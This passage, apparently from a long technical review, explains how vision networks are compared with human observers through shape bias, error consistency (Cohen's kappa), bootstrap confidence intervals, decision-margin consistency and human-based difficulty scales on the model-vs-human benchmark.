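People's shape bias was 95.9%. The four networks ranged from 17.2% for VGG-16 to 42.9% for AlexNet, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. ResNet-50 reached 81% after the stylised training described earlier, so its architecture did not make a preference for texture unavoidable. In a control experiment, people told to ignore shape and report the texture still showed a substantial shape bias.

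The formula ignores every trial in which the answer matched neither cue. Wolff and colleagues, citing work by Doshi and colleagues, object that a model can therefore get a high shape bias by recognising the shapes in a few images and giving nonsense answers on the rest. For example, a model that gives 600 shape answers, 400 texture answers and 200 others on the 1,200 images has a shape bias of 60%. A model that gives 95 shape answers, 5 texture answers and 1,100 others has a shape bias of 95%, almost the same as people's, although it recognised the shape in only 8% of the images.

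Answers that match neither the shape nor the texture are common even among people. People chose the shape's category on about 78% of cue-conflict images and had a shape bias of 95.9%, so roughly a fifth of their answers matched neither cue. A shape bias is hard to interpret without the share of trials it is based on, which the 2018 study reported alongside its results.

### What narrowed the gaps in 2021

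Geirhos and colleagues distinguished two gaps between people and networks. The robustness gap concerns how many altered pictures a network gets right, and the consistency gap concerns whether they are the same ones people get right. By 2021 the best models had closed the robustness gap on most of the sets. Noisy Student's overall accuracy was 0.829 and the best vision transformer's was 0.733, compared with 0.72 for people. The consistency gap was still large. Wolff and colleagues put the average kappa between people at 0.43. ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.208 with people and CLIP had 0.281, so CLIP's consistency gap was about a third smaller than ResNet-50's.

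More training data improved robustness the most. Training ResNet-50 with the SWSL method on 940 million images raised its accuracy from 0.559 to 0.677, but its kappa only from 0.208 to 0.211. The large vision transformer was more accurate when trained on 14 million images than on 1 million, but its kappa fell from 0.222 to 0.206. Across all 52 models, however, those trained on large datasets tended to have higher kappas, and Geirhos and colleagues concluded that more data often makes mistakes more human-like. The individual comparisons suggest that dataset size alone does not explain the higher kappas.

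Self-supervised training made little difference. Three of the eight self-supervised models, all versions of SimCLR, performed unusually well on images with noise, low contrast or coarse structure removed. But SimCLR trains on photographs with random changes of colour, blur and cropping, and ordinary supervised networks trained with the same changes did just as well. The improvement came from the altered training images, not the self-supervised objective.

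From the weakest to the strongest of the five versions of adversarial training, accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.501, and rotating the pictures by 90 degrees reduced accuracy by 50%. Shape bias rose steadily with the strength of the training. Kappa rose from 0.178 to 0.240, which means the networks' mistakes became more like people's, a change that accuracy alone would not have shown.

Geirhos and colleagues also tried to find out why CLIP did so well. The amount of data was probably not the reason, since Noisy Student had nearly as much and one of the lowest kappas. Better labels didn't explain it either, because a ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels for the ImageNet pictures was no more robust than a standard one. A ResNet-50 trained with CLIP's own method also did poorly on altered pictures. They concluded that the combination of CLIP's objective with a vision transformer mattered, though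 they could not say why.

Averages over the 17 sets hide a sharp difference between two groups of them. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred photographs, people were more robust than the models, and a model's accuracy predicted its kappa with people almost perfectly. On sketches, CLIP and the SWSL models came close to the human level. On the other twelve sets, where the best models were more accurate than people, more accurate models did not have higher kappa.

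Part of this division probably arises because the maximum possible kappa falls as two accuracies move apart. Improving a network's accuracy therefore raises the maximum while the network is less accurate than people, and lowers it once the network is more accurate. This makes the near-perfect relation on the five sets weaker evidence of increasingly human-like processing than it appears.

In the 2021 study, Geirhos and colleagues suggested that such different networks make the same mistakes because they learn the same shortcuts, cues that happen to work on the shared training pictures. If so, changing the training pictures should alter a network's mistakes more than changing its architecture. On line drawings, ResNet-50 had a kappa of 0.68 with VGG-16, which has a different design but the same training set, and only 0.10 with a ResNet-50 trained on stylised pictures. On silhouettes the two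 values were almost equal, at 0.71 and 0.67. The line-drawing result supports the shortcut explanation but doesn't settle it, because training on stylised pictures can also change a network's accuracy, which by itself limits kappa.

### A different trio in later papers

Later papers often summarise the benchmark by shape bias, error consistency and accuracy on the out-of-distribution images. Wolff and colleagues report human averages of 0.96, 0.43 and 0.72 on these measures. Only error consistency is also part of the mean rank, so a good score on model-vs-human can mean quite different things in different papers.

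Using accuracy instead of accuracy difference matters most for models that outperform people. Noisy Student ranked first of the 52 models for accuracy but eighth for accuracy difference, because it was more accurate than people. Accuracy was a reasonable stand-in for human-likeness when every network was less accurate than people, but some networks are now more accurate.

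## How uncertain error consistency scores are

In the 2021 error consistency ranking, the models in third to seventh place have kappas between 0.243 and 0.237. A difference that small is meaningful only if it would still appear when the experiment was repeated with other pictures of the same kind. Klein and colleagues estimated how much kappa is likely to change in such a repeat and presented the results at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Three of the five researchers had helped develop error consistency, the model-vs-human benchmark, or both, so they were partly correcting their own earlier work.

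Kappa is noisy because it depends on a small number of shared mistakes. In the earlier example with 160 images, the person was right on 80% and the model on 70%, and kappa was 0.21. If the model had failed on one more of the images that the person got wrong, kappa would have been 0.23.

### Resampling the trials

Klein and colleagues estimated this noise without new experiments by using the bootstrap, a standard method that treats the existing data as a stand-in for all the data researchers might have collected. In the example, a computer draws 160 pictures at random from the original 160, putting each one back before the next draw, so some pictures appear several times and more than a third do not appear at all. Each picture keeps both the person's result and the model's, because kappa concerns agreement on the same picture. The computer calculates kappa for the new set and repeats the procedure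 thousands of times. The range that holds the middle 95% of these kappas is the 95% confidence interval.

A formula for large samples gives nearly the same interval with less work, roughly 0.05 to 0.37 for the example. A kappa of 0.21 from 160 images is therefore compatible both with almost no agreement beyond chance and with the 0.33 that pairs of people reached on cue-conflict images. The version of the formula matters, because Cohen's original from 1960 was wrong. He helped correct it in 1969, but Geirhos and colleagues noted in 2020 that influential publications still used the old one.

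A model's score on model-vs-human is an average of averages, so estimating its uncertainty takes more steps. Klein and colleagues resampled the trials 10,000 times. Each time, they recalculated each model's kappa with every person at every distortion strength, then averaged over people, strengths and the 17 sets, as the benchmark does. This gave 10,000 versions of each model's final score and of the ranking.

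The method as described resamples trials but not participants, so the intervals show how much the scores depend on the choice of pictures, but not how much they would change with different participants. Most of the sets have only four participants.

### Testing against independent observers

A confidence interval gives the range of kappa values consistent with the data. Klein and colleagues also provide a test of whether kappa is zero, the value two classifiers would get on average if their mistakes were independent.

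The test simulates a person and a model whose errors are independent. The person's true accuracy is probably close to the measured 80% but could be a little higher or lower, so the computer draws a plausible value from a probability distribution based on the 128 right and 32 wrong answers. It does the same for the model. It then generates 160 right or wrong answers for each, independently, and calculates kappa. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of simulated kappas at least as far from zero as the real one. In the example, independent observers would produce a kappa at least 0.21 away from zero in fewer than one experiment in a hundred.

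The 2020 study had already simulated independent observers to find the range of kappas that chance produces. With 160 trials and equal accuracies, that range is about −0.15 to 0.15. It narrows with more trials, so even a tiny kappa can be significant. ResNet-50's average kappa with people was only 0.068 on the 1,280 cue-conflict images, but two independent observers with the same accuracies would rarely exceed 0.03.

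Klein and colleagues tested CLIP, the best model on the benchmark, against human participants and found significant agreement in most conditions. Significant agreement is easy to reach, because any two systems that find blurry pictures harder than sharp ones will show it. It also doesn't help to rank models, since two models' scores can both differ significantly from zero without differing significantly from each other.

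### Kappa as a rate of copying

A kappa of 0.21 is hard to picture, so Klein and colleagues interpret kappa in terms of how often one classifier copies the other's result. With probability *c*, the model copies whether the person was right or wrong, and otherwise it answers independently. Real networks don't work this way, but the copying rate gives kappa a concrete meaning and lets the researchers simulate data with any kappa they choose.

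If the two accuracies are equal, kappa is simply the copying rate. The pair always agrees on copied answers and agrees on the rest as often as chance predicts:

observed = *c* + (1 − *c*) × expected

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives κ = *c*. If the accuracies differ, a mismatch factor *f* comes in:

κ = *c* × *f*, where *f* = 2*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) / (1 − expected)

Here *p₁* is the accuracy of the person whose results the model copies. In the example, *f* is 0.32/0.38, or 0.84, so a kappa of 0.21 corresponds to copying 25% of the responses.

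Counting images confirms this. The model copies the person's results on 40 of the 160 images, which gives 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones. On the other 120 images, it is right two thirds of the time, whether or not the person is. Together, these reproduce the original table, with 96 images that both get right and 16 that both get wrong.

The copying rate can also be calculated without imagining any copying, by subtracting the model's accuracy on the images the person got wrong from its accuracy on the images the person got right. The model was right on 96 of the 128 images the person got right (75%) and on 16 of the 32 the person got wrong (50%), so the copying rate is 25%.

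If the model still copies the person on 40 images but gets the other 120 right, its accuracy rises to 95% and kappa rises too, even though it copies the person no more often.

| | Model right on 70% | Model right on 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Copying rate | 25% | 25% |
| Observed agreement | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Expected agreement | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Observed minus expected | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 1 minus expected | 0.38 | 0.23 |
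| Mismatch factor | 0.84 | 1.39 |
| Kappa | 0.21 | 0.35 |

Agreement exceeds chance by 8 percentage points in both cases. Kappa is higher for the second model only because it divides those 8 points by a smaller number. A reader who saw only the two kappas would probably conclude that the second model was much more like the person.

The copying rate depends on which classifier is assumed to copy the other. In the original example, the rate would be 19% instead of 25% if the person copied the model, with the same kappa. Comparisons between models therefore need to always treat people as the source.

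Copying is also a misleading word for some of what kappa measures. In the earlier example of easy and hard images, a kappa of 0.38 would count as copying 38% of the responses, although the two classifiers had nothing in common except which images they found hard. *More Accurate, Less Human*, a 2026 study of how vision models group the parts of a picture, rewrites kappa as twice the covariance between a model's correctness and people's accuracy on each image, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement, and calls it a measure of how well difficulty aligns. The same kappa can be described as copying or as aligned difficulty, and neither description explains why the model and the person fail together.

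### Why people should be right half the time

Klein and colleagues strongly recommend choosing images on which people are right half the time. If *p₁* is 0.5, the numerator of the mismatch factor is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.5. The expected agreement is also 0.5 whatever the model's accuracy, because a person who is right on half the images will agree with any model half the time by chance. The factor is then 0.5/0.5, or 1, so kappa equals the copying rate for every model.

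They add that, without this precaution, a network that outperforms people may seem less human-like just because it is more accurate. The warning is right but needs some care, because at a fixed copying rate the mismatch factor has the opposite effect, and the more accurate model in the table gets the higher kappa. Accurate networks are held back because they make too few mistakes to copy many of a person's. The model with 95% accuracy makes 8 mistakes and the person makes 32, so the model cannot copy more than a quarter of the person's results.

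Choosing harder images, as recommended, makes kappa easier to interpret, but that limit still keeps very accurate networks from scoring well. If the person is right on half of the 160 images and the model is still right on 95%, the model's 8 mistakes can match at most 8 of the person's 80, so neither the copying rate nor kappa can exceed 10%.

Researchers who already have their data can get much of the benefit by dividing kappa by the mismatch factor, which they can calculate from the two accuracies. This gives the copying rate, which they can compare across models even if people were right on 80% of the images. They should still report each model's accuracy with it, because accuracy limits how high the rate can be.

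### How many trials it takes

Researchers can also use the copying model to estimate how precise an experiment will be before they run it. They choose two accuracies, a true kappa and a number of trials, simulate the experiment many times, and see how widely the measured kappas vary. For a true kappa of 0.5, Klein and colleagues found that the interval is still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials, which is roughly the size of the gap between people and machines on model-vs-human.

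The corrected formula from 1969 gives the same width at 400 trials if both classifiers are right on 75% of the images. The table shows the formula's estimates of the 95% interval's width for other cases, again with a true kappa of 0.5 and equal accuracies.

| Accuracy of both classifiers | 160 trials | 400 trials | 1,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 75% | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
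| 90% | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 95% | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.25 |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many trials, which is slow when a person has to complete every one. The intervals are also much wider at high accuracy, because there are few mistakes to compare. At 95% accuracy, each classifier makes only 8 mistakes in 160 trials.

When accuracy is close to 100%, the estimates are also too low on average, because kappa is 0 whenever one classifier makes no mistakes. A classifier that is right 99% of the time will make no mistakes in about one in five experiments of 160 trials, and each of those experiments gives a kappa of 0 even if the true value is 0.5. The same happens when accuracy is close to 0% and a classifier gets every picture wrong. Running more trials per experiment reduces this bias, but averaging many small experiments does not, because they are all biased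 in the same direction.

Klein and colleagues suggest at least 1,000 trials per classifier. They also suggest aiming for an accuracy of about 75% and staying below 90%, which doesn't quite fit their advice that people should be right half the time. An accuracy of 50% makes kappa equal to the copying rate, but participants lose motivation if they fail too often, and 75% is closer to normal practice in psychophysics. If people are right on 75% of the images, the mismatch factor is 0.75 for a model at 50% accuracy and 1.36 for one at 95%, so aiming for 75% leaves a substantial distortion to correct.

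### Model-vs-human with intervals

Conditions in model-vs-human contain between 160 and 640 images, so a single kappa from the benchmark is imprecise. The final scores are considerably more stable because they average over people, distortion strengths and image sets. Klein and colleagues show that the intervals are wide for phase scrambling alone (one of the twelve distortions, which disrupts a picture's spatial structure) but not for the overall average.

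The main result of the 2021 study still holds. People agree with one another more than any model agrees with people, and the uncertainty in the scores is too small to explain the gap. However, confidence intervals account only for random variation, so they don't correct for the advantage people get from having similar accuracies. Klein and colleagues considered dropping the conditions in which a model's accuracy is far from people's, but each model would then have been tested on a different selection of images, and the scores would no longer have been comparable.

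The order of the models is less certain. Every model's interval overlaps that of at least one neighbour in the ranking. Klein and colleagues measured how much the order changes by comparing the original ranking with each of the 10,000 bootstrapped rankings, using Kendall's tau. Tau is the share of pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average tau was 0.88.

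The paper describes this as an 88% chance that a pair of models keeps its order, but by its own definition, 88 points is the difference between the share of pairs that keep their order (94%) and the share that are reversed (6%). The 52 models form 1,326 pairs, so about 80 pairs are reversed in a typical bootstrap, probably mostly pairs with similar scores. The ranking can therefore distinguish models near the top from those near the bottom, but it can't reliably order models only a few places apart, such as third and seventh.

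Klein and colleagues conclude from the overlapping intervals that the benchmark doesn't resolve the differences between models. This is slightly too strong as a general rule, because all the models label the same pictures. A sample of pictures that raises one model's score may also raise another's, and the difference between them can then be quite certain even though their intervals overlap. A better check is to calculate the difference in every bootstrap sample and see whether the middle 95% of those differences includes zero. This would probably separate some pairs whose intervals overlap, but is unlikely to separate models that differ by only 0.001.

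### What Brain-Score's behavioural part measures

Brain-Score combines many neural and behavioural benchmarks. According to *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026), the neural scores measure how well a network predicts activity in four areas of the primate visual system (V1, V2, V4 and IT), while the behavioural score compares the network's predictions with human performance in recognising objects. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes the behavioural part as a test of whether a model predicts the pattern of people's successes and failures, so its aim is not to measure accuracy.

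Researchers have measured that pattern in more than one way. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019), which introduced CORnet-S, used 240 images and about 300,000 human responses. For each image, it compared the true object with each possible wrong answer. If a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "bear" 0.2, its score for dog against bear is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.75. The behavioural score is the correlation between these values and people's choices. Unlike kappa, this measure takes into account which wrong answers are more likely. A network with perfect accuracy doesn't get a perfect score, because people make mistakes that it fails to predict.

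*How aligned are different alignment metrics?* (2024) reports that Brain-Score's behavioural part had come to include error consistency by 2024. Brain-Score takes the human answers for this measure from model-vs-human and divides a model's kappa in each condition by the kappa between people. A model with a kappa of 0.2 scores 0.5 if the kappa between people is 0.4, and 1 if it is 0.2. An error in the model's kappa therefore changes the score more when people agree less. An error of 0.05 becomes 0.125 when the kappa between people is 0.4, and 0.25 when it is 0.2.

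Klein and colleagues reversed this division to recover the original kappas. Brain-Score doesn't store the models' answers to individual pictures, which the ordinary bootstrap needs, so they used the copying model to generate artificial answers with the right kappa. This requires the accuracies of both the person and the model. They had the human accuracies from model-vs-human but not the models', so they worked out the range of model accuracies that each kappa allows and used the middle. They repeated the analysis with the lowest possible accuracies, which gave the narrowest intervals.

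A CLIP model again came first, but the intervals were so wide that any of the top ten models could have been second. The true uncertainty may be even larger, because Klein and colleagues simulated a separate set of answers for each person, whereas a real network gives one set that researchers compare with everyone's. If a real network's answers to a few pictures are unusual, all of its kappas are affected together, so averaging over people removes less noise than it does in the simulation. These results concern only the part of Brain-Score that uses error consistency, not the older correlation measure or the neural scores.

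### Using a ranking built on kappa

Klein and colleagues recommend that every benchmark show an interval around each score and report how stable its ranking is. For error consistency, this would show that many apparent winners can't be reliably separated from the models ranked near them. Moving from seventh to third on model-vs-human, for example, takes a kappa increase of 0.006, which is too small to support a claim that a new network is more human-like.

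The mean rank makes this harder to notice because it does not show how close the kappas are. The other two measures in the mean rank also have random errors, which the re-analysis of kappa does not cover.

Noisy ranks also affect studies that relate them to another property of the models. If models that decide more like people really have more interpretable units, random errors in the ranking would, on average, make that relation look weaker than it is. The effect would be modest with 52 models spread over the whole list, but it could hide the relation completely with a handful of models that have similar kappas.

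## Comparing the order in which images are hard

A bootstrap interval shows how much kappa depends on the choice of pictures. Kappa also depends on random variation in each participant's answers, because people often answer differently when they see the same picture again, whereas most networks always give the same answer. In *Decision-margin consistency*, Alvarez and Konkle (2024) therefore propose comparing how hard each picture is for people and for networks, instead of whether they got it right on one occasion.

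### How often people agree with themselves

To measure this variability, the two researchers repeated the 2020 line-drawing experiment online. Each of 45 participants saw 80 drawings twice, for 50 milliseconds each time. Average accuracy was 80%. Kappa between two people was 0.31. Kappa between a person's own first and second answers, given a few minutes apart, was only 0.54, far below the value of 1 for perfect agreement.

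The first and second answers, scored as right or wrong, had a correlation of 0.55. Alvarez and Konkle square this number and conclude that up to 69% of the variation in single answers is noise, which seems too high. When two measurements are equally noisy, their unsquared correlation is the stable share of the variation, so noise accounts for about 45%.

Signal detection theory, the subject of a 1966 textbook that David Green co-wrote, explains how such noise arises. On each trial, the observer has some evidence for every possible answer and chooses the answer with the most. Part of this evidence is fixed by the picture and the observer, and the rest varies randomly from trial to trial. The margin is the evidence for the right answer minus the evidence for the strongest wrong one.

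Suppose two observers have identical stable margins, and their noise is independent and follows a bell curve. The table shows three pictures of dogs for which "bear" is the only serious alternative.

| Picture | Stable margin, in standard deviations of the noise | Chance of a right answer | Chance that only one of the two is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog in full view | 2 | 98% | 4% |
| Dog half hidden | 0.5 | 69% | 43% |
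| Dog shaped like a bear | 0 | 50% | 50% |

The observers agree completely about which pictures are hard, but on the half-hidden dog one is right and the other wrong almost half the time. The same applies to the two classifiers in the earlier example of easy and hard images. Their kappa of 0.38 seemed high for a pair that might be alike only in which images are hard for them, but it is just as correct to call it low for two identical observers with noise.

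### Margins for networks and for people

A network's margin can be read directly from its scores for each category before it converts them into probabilities. For each picture, Alvarez and Konkle calculate

margin = (score of the right category − highest score of a wrong category) / √2

If a network shown a dog gives "dog" a score of 5.0, "bear" 3.6, and everything else less, the margin is (5.0 − 3.6)/√2, or about 1. The margin is negative if the network is wrong. Dividing by √2 makes the margin a geometric distance from the line on which the two scores are equal, and doesn't affect the correlations.

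Nobody can read a person's evidence in this way, so the researchers use the share of right answers to each picture as a stand-in for the human margin. In the table above, a larger margin always goes with a higher chance of a right answer. Using this share assumes that people don't favour some answers regardless of the picture.

One person's accuracy on a single picture is difficult to measure. If their true accuracy is 75%, it takes about 300 repetitions to measure it to within 5 percentage points, and by then they would have memorized the picture. The researchers therefore average over people and look only at the differences between pictures. In their simulations, 20 to 40 participants were enough for the measured accuracies to correlate above 0.9 with the true ones. Decision-margin consistency is the Pearson correlation across all the pictures between two sets of margins, or between a network's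 margins and people's accuracies.

To measure agreement among people, researchers split the participants into two equal groups, average each group's accuracy on each image, and correlate the two sets of averages. This correlation, *r*, is the split-half reliability. Each group's averages are noisier than the full set's because they use only half the data, so researchers adjust *r* upwards with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*). A split-half correlation of 0.6 becomes 1.2/1.6, or 0.75.

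They applied the measure to the silhouettes, line drawings and cue-conflict images from 2020, using data from the original human participants and a range of networks trained on ImageNet. On all three sets, agreement among people was much higher than it had been with kappa. It also exceeded agreement among networks, which reverses the 2020 result. Agreement among networks rose too, because a margin distinguishes a narrow miss from a wide one. But agreement between people and networks rose only slightly, so the gap between the two groups was, if anything, wider.

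Some of the sharp rise follows from averaging over people. The Spearman–Brown formula also works for groups of any size. If the answers of two individuals correlate at *r*, the averages of two groups of *n* people correlate at

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

In the repeated experiment, *r* was 0.33 for single answers. With that value, averages over ten people (the number in the 2020 data) would correlate at 0.83 and averages over forty at 0.95, although no two individuals would agree more than before. Averaging removes both each person's noise and lasting differences between people. The comparison with networks is therefore uneven, because it compares agreement between two groups of people with agreement between two single networks. To claim that people agree more than networks do, one would have to average over groups of networks too, or estimate how well two individuals would agree without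 noise.

### Dividing out the noise

That estimate is possible with a correction that Rajalingham, Issa and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale, High-Resolution Comparison of the Core Visual Object Recognition Behavior*, used to compare people, monkeys and networks. They divide the correlation between a model and people by the square root of the product of the two split-half reliabilities:

corrected = *r*(model, human) / √(*r*(model, model) × *r*(human, human))

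Suppose the raw correlation is 0.36, the human reliability is 0.64 and the model's is 0.81. The square root of 0.64 × 0.81 is 0.72, so the corrected correlation is 0.36/0.72, or 0.50. If the model always gives the same output for a given image, its reliability is 1 and the corrected correlation is 0.36/0.80, or 0.45. With this correction, a perfect copy of the human average should score 1 however few trials the researchers collect.

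In the line-drawing experiment, two people's single answers correlate at 0.33 with each other and at 0.55 with their own second answers, so the corrected correlation between people is 0.33/0.55, or 0.60. Averaging each person's two answers provides a check. When Alvarez and Konkle did this, the correlation between people rose to 0.43. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the reliability of those averages is 0.71, and 0.43/0.71 is again about 0.60. Noise therefore explains a large part of the disagreement between two people, but they also find somewhat different drawings hard. The corrected figure of 0.60 is the one to compare with the agreement between two networks.

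Rajalingham and colleagues kept the noise small by pooling more than 900,000 trials from 1,472 people. In each trial, a person saw an object in front of an unrelated background for a tenth of a second, then chose which of two objects it was. For each of 240 images, the researchers measured how well people could tell its object from the others, then subtracted the average for all images of that object. This left only the differences between images of the same object, such as two pictures of a camel.

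The networks matched people about as well as macaques did on which objects were hard, but less well than macaques did on which images of an object were hard. For images, Inception-v3, the most human-like network, had a corrected correlation of 0.62 with the large pool of people, compared with 0.77 for five macaques and 0.96 for a separate group of five people. Fine-tuning Inception-v3 on similar images, giving it a retina-like input and changing the read-out did not significantly raise this correlation.

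The correction can also mislead. When the reliability is low, a small error in it changes the result a lot. In the first example, a human reliability of 0.10 would turn the same raw correlation of 0.36 into 1.26, which is impossible for a true correlation. The numerator and denominator must come from equal amounts of data. Rajalingham and colleagues used half the trials for both. Correlating the model with all the human data but dividing by the uncorrected reliability of the halves would make the result about a tenth too high in this example.

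Noise that the two halves share is a less visible problem. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) use a similar correction in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, and note that it removes the bias only if the noise is independent and additive. If participants remember their first answer to a drawing and repeat it, their answers look more reliable than they are, and the correction is too small. The correction also depends on what the researchers split, because lasting differences between people count as noise if they split the participants into groups, but as signal if they split each person's trials.

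Reporting the raw correlation and the human reliability side by side is safer. Bai, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels over Symbols*, do roughly this for visual memory tasks, comparing each model's correlation with people against people's consistency among themselves. A network that only matches this human consistency can still improve, because the maximum correlation is higher. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) puts that maximum at the square root of the product of the human and model reliabilities. If the human reliability is 0.64, a noise-free model of the average person, with a reliability of 1, could reach 0.80.

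The highest possible correlation with people depends on the amount of human data. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), which concerns ratings of how safe a street looks, this maximum rises from 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.87 with twenty.

### Correlating the ranks

Decision-margin consistency has another weakness when used to compare people with networks. A person's accuracy on a picture cannot exceed 100%, but a network's margin can keep growing. Pictures that everybody gets right all have the same accuracy, but their margins may differ widely. The relation between accuracy and margin is therefore curved, and an ordinary correlation understates it.

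Spearman rank correlation avoids most of this problem because it uses only the order. It is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. If no items are tied, it equals

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of items. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In this invented example, rank 1 is the hardest image, which means the highest error rate for people and the lowest confidence in the right category for the model.

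| Image | Human error rate | Human rank | Model confidence | Model rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car in fog | 60% | 1 | 0.30 | 2 | 1 |
| Blurred dog | 45% | 2 | 0.85 | 4 | 4 |
| Chair from behind | 30% | 3 | 0.10 | 1 | 4 |
| Small clock | 10% | 4 | 0.60 | 3 | 1 |
| Bird on a branch | 2% | 5 | 0.99 | 5 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so ρ is 1 − 60/120, or 0.5. Raising the model's confidence in the bird to 0.9999 would not change ρ. Five images are far too few to draw a conclusion, because more than a fifth of all possible orders of five items would give a ρ of 0.5 or more.

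Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Angular Visual Hardness*, calculated the same statistic for 29,987 ImageNet photographs. They measured human difficulty by the share of annotators who picked a photograph as an example of its category. This share had a rank correlation of 0.325 with ResNet-50's confidence in the right category, and a slightly higher one, 0.36, with a measure based on the angle between the network's representation of the photograph and the weights for the right category.

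Both correlations shrank when the researchers divided the photographs into five groups by human difficulty. For confidence, the correlation was 0.19 among the 837 hardest photographs and 0.06 among the 8,811 that nearly all annotators had picked. Correlations tend to fall when items are more alike, and the small differences left within a group are partly annotator noise. Still, ResNet-50's confidence evidently predicted poorly which of two fairly easy photographs people found easier.

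People and networks agree much better about extreme cases. Meding and colleagues asked people which of two photographs would be easier for a network. When one was "trivial" and the other "impossible", people chose correctly 81% of the time.

A similar result for pictures designed to be easy, medium or hard is weaker than it looks. Huang, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *Do Vision Models Develop Human-Like Progressive Difficulty Understanding?*, generated sets of three pictures, such as a dog in full view, partly hidden and mostly hidden. On more than 85% of the sets, most networks never got a harder picture right after failing an easier one. But a network that is right on 95% of the easy pictures, 85% of the medium ones and 60% of the hard ones would show the same pattern on 87% of the sets even if its mistakes were independent.

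### Difficulty and shared mistakes

A difficulty order does not depend on overall accuracy the way kappa does. Low accuracy on the cue-conflict images severely limited the networks' kappa with people, but even a network that gets most of these images wrong could in principle have a rank correlation of 1, if its margins decreased as the images got harder for people. Neither noisy answers nor a gap in accuracy can easily explain the low agreement that remains in decision-margin consistency, so it is better evidence of different processing than the low kappas of 2020.

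Qian and colleagues reached a similar result from recordings of neurons. They used a linear read-out to estimate, for each image, how strongly the activity in two macaques' visual areas favoured one category over another, and did the same for networks. After the noise correction, these values correlated at 0.57 between the monkeys and at 0.29, on average, between a monkey and a network. Among 43 networks trained on ImageNet, the more accurate ones matched the monkeys less well. Two monkeys are a small sample, but averaging over 50 presentations of each image removed much of the noise.

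They also found that part of the high kappa between networks in 2020 came from the read-out. Averaging the probabilities of related ImageNet labels made the networks strongly favour certain categories on line drawings, and shared preferences count as agreement. Margins from such category scores could reflect the same preferences. Alvarez and Konkle acknowledge that a read-out trained on the 16 categories might change their exact results.

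A high correlation between difficulty orders is harder to interpret than a low one, because it measures shared difficulty, which is what made a moderate kappa weak evidence of shared features. The correlation also doesn't measure how accurate a network is. A network that is wrong on every picture can have a perfect correlation, so the correlation needs to be reported together with accuracy.

People and networks can have more in common than the order in which they find images hard. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) examined a network that can spend more time on some images than on others. On small photographs from CIFAR-10, the network's processing time had a rank correlation of 0.26 with people's reaction times, even after the researchers controlled for human accuracy on each image. Some of this correlation may still reflect difficulty, because about 50 human judgments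 per image measure accuracy imperfectly. But it suggests that people can take longer on some images than on others they classify equally accurately, and that the network tends to be slow on the same ones.

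## Matching difficulty to human performance and comparing wrong labels

A difficulty order compares pictures within one set. To find out whether a network agrees with people more on blurred pictures than on noisy ones, researchers need to know whether the blur and the noise are equally hard for people. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) built a scale of difficulty for people from 14 of the 17 sets in model-vs-human. They then compared 31 models with people at matched levels of difficulty, looking at which pictures the models got wrong and which wrong labels they chose.

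### A difficulty scale based on people

Every distortion has its own settings, and their numbers aren't directly comparable. Low-pass filtering blurs a picture, and a higher setting blurs it more. High-pass filtering removes coarse structure and leaves fine detail, and a lower setting is stronger. A low-pass setting of 5 and a high-pass setting of 1 are about equally hard for people. Counting steps from the mildest setting doesn't make them comparable either, because at the second-strongest setting people still do better than chance on low-pass pictures but not on high-pass ones.

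Some researchers have instead used a reference network's errors to measure difficulty, but the scale then reflects that network's quirks. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors*, found that difficulty for networks is a poor predictor of difficulty for people. They sorted small photographs by the confidence of 13 networks and fitted a line to accuracy at each confidence level. The slope was 1.00 for the networks but 0.11 for people. When they sorted the photographs by how long people took to label them, or by how much people disagreed, both people and networks did worse on the harder ones. This may be partly because the networks had learned from people's labels, including the mistaken ones.

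Xu and colleagues therefore start from human accuracy, *a*, and convert it to a logit:

logit(*a*) = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*))

The conversion stretches the scale near 100%, where accuracies bunch together. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of mistakes, and on the logit scale it counts almost four times as much as a fall from 55% to 50%. The difficulty score is Glass's delta, a standard measure of the size of an effect:

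score = (mean logit with distortion − mean logit without) / (standard deviation without)

The reference values come from 28 human accuracies on undistorted pictures. The logits of these accuracies have a mean of 2.14 (an accuracy of about 89%) and a standard deviation of 0.28. The table shows what the scores would be if all four participants in a condition were equally accurate.

| People's accuracy | Logit | Difficulty score |
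|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.2 |
| 80% | 1.39 | −2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | −7.6 |
| 25% | −1.10 | −11.6 |
| 6.25% (guessing) | −2.71 | −17.3 |

Glass's delta divides only by the spread of the undistorted accuracies. Dividing by each distortion's own spread would make a distortion look milder than it is when participants differed widely on it. But since every condition shares the same reference mean and divisor, the score ranks the conditions exactly by their average logits. Using human accuracy is therefore the useful step, and the rest of the calculation mostly sets the units.

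The researchers fitted overlapping bell curves to the scores. Four was the best number of curves by two standard criteria, and they call the resulting groups regimes. The reference regime contains undistorted and barely distorted pictures. People's accuracy is moderately reduced in the near regime, severely reduced in the far regime, and at chance in the extreme regime. The far regime is the least clearly defined, probably because few of the benchmark's settings fall in it.

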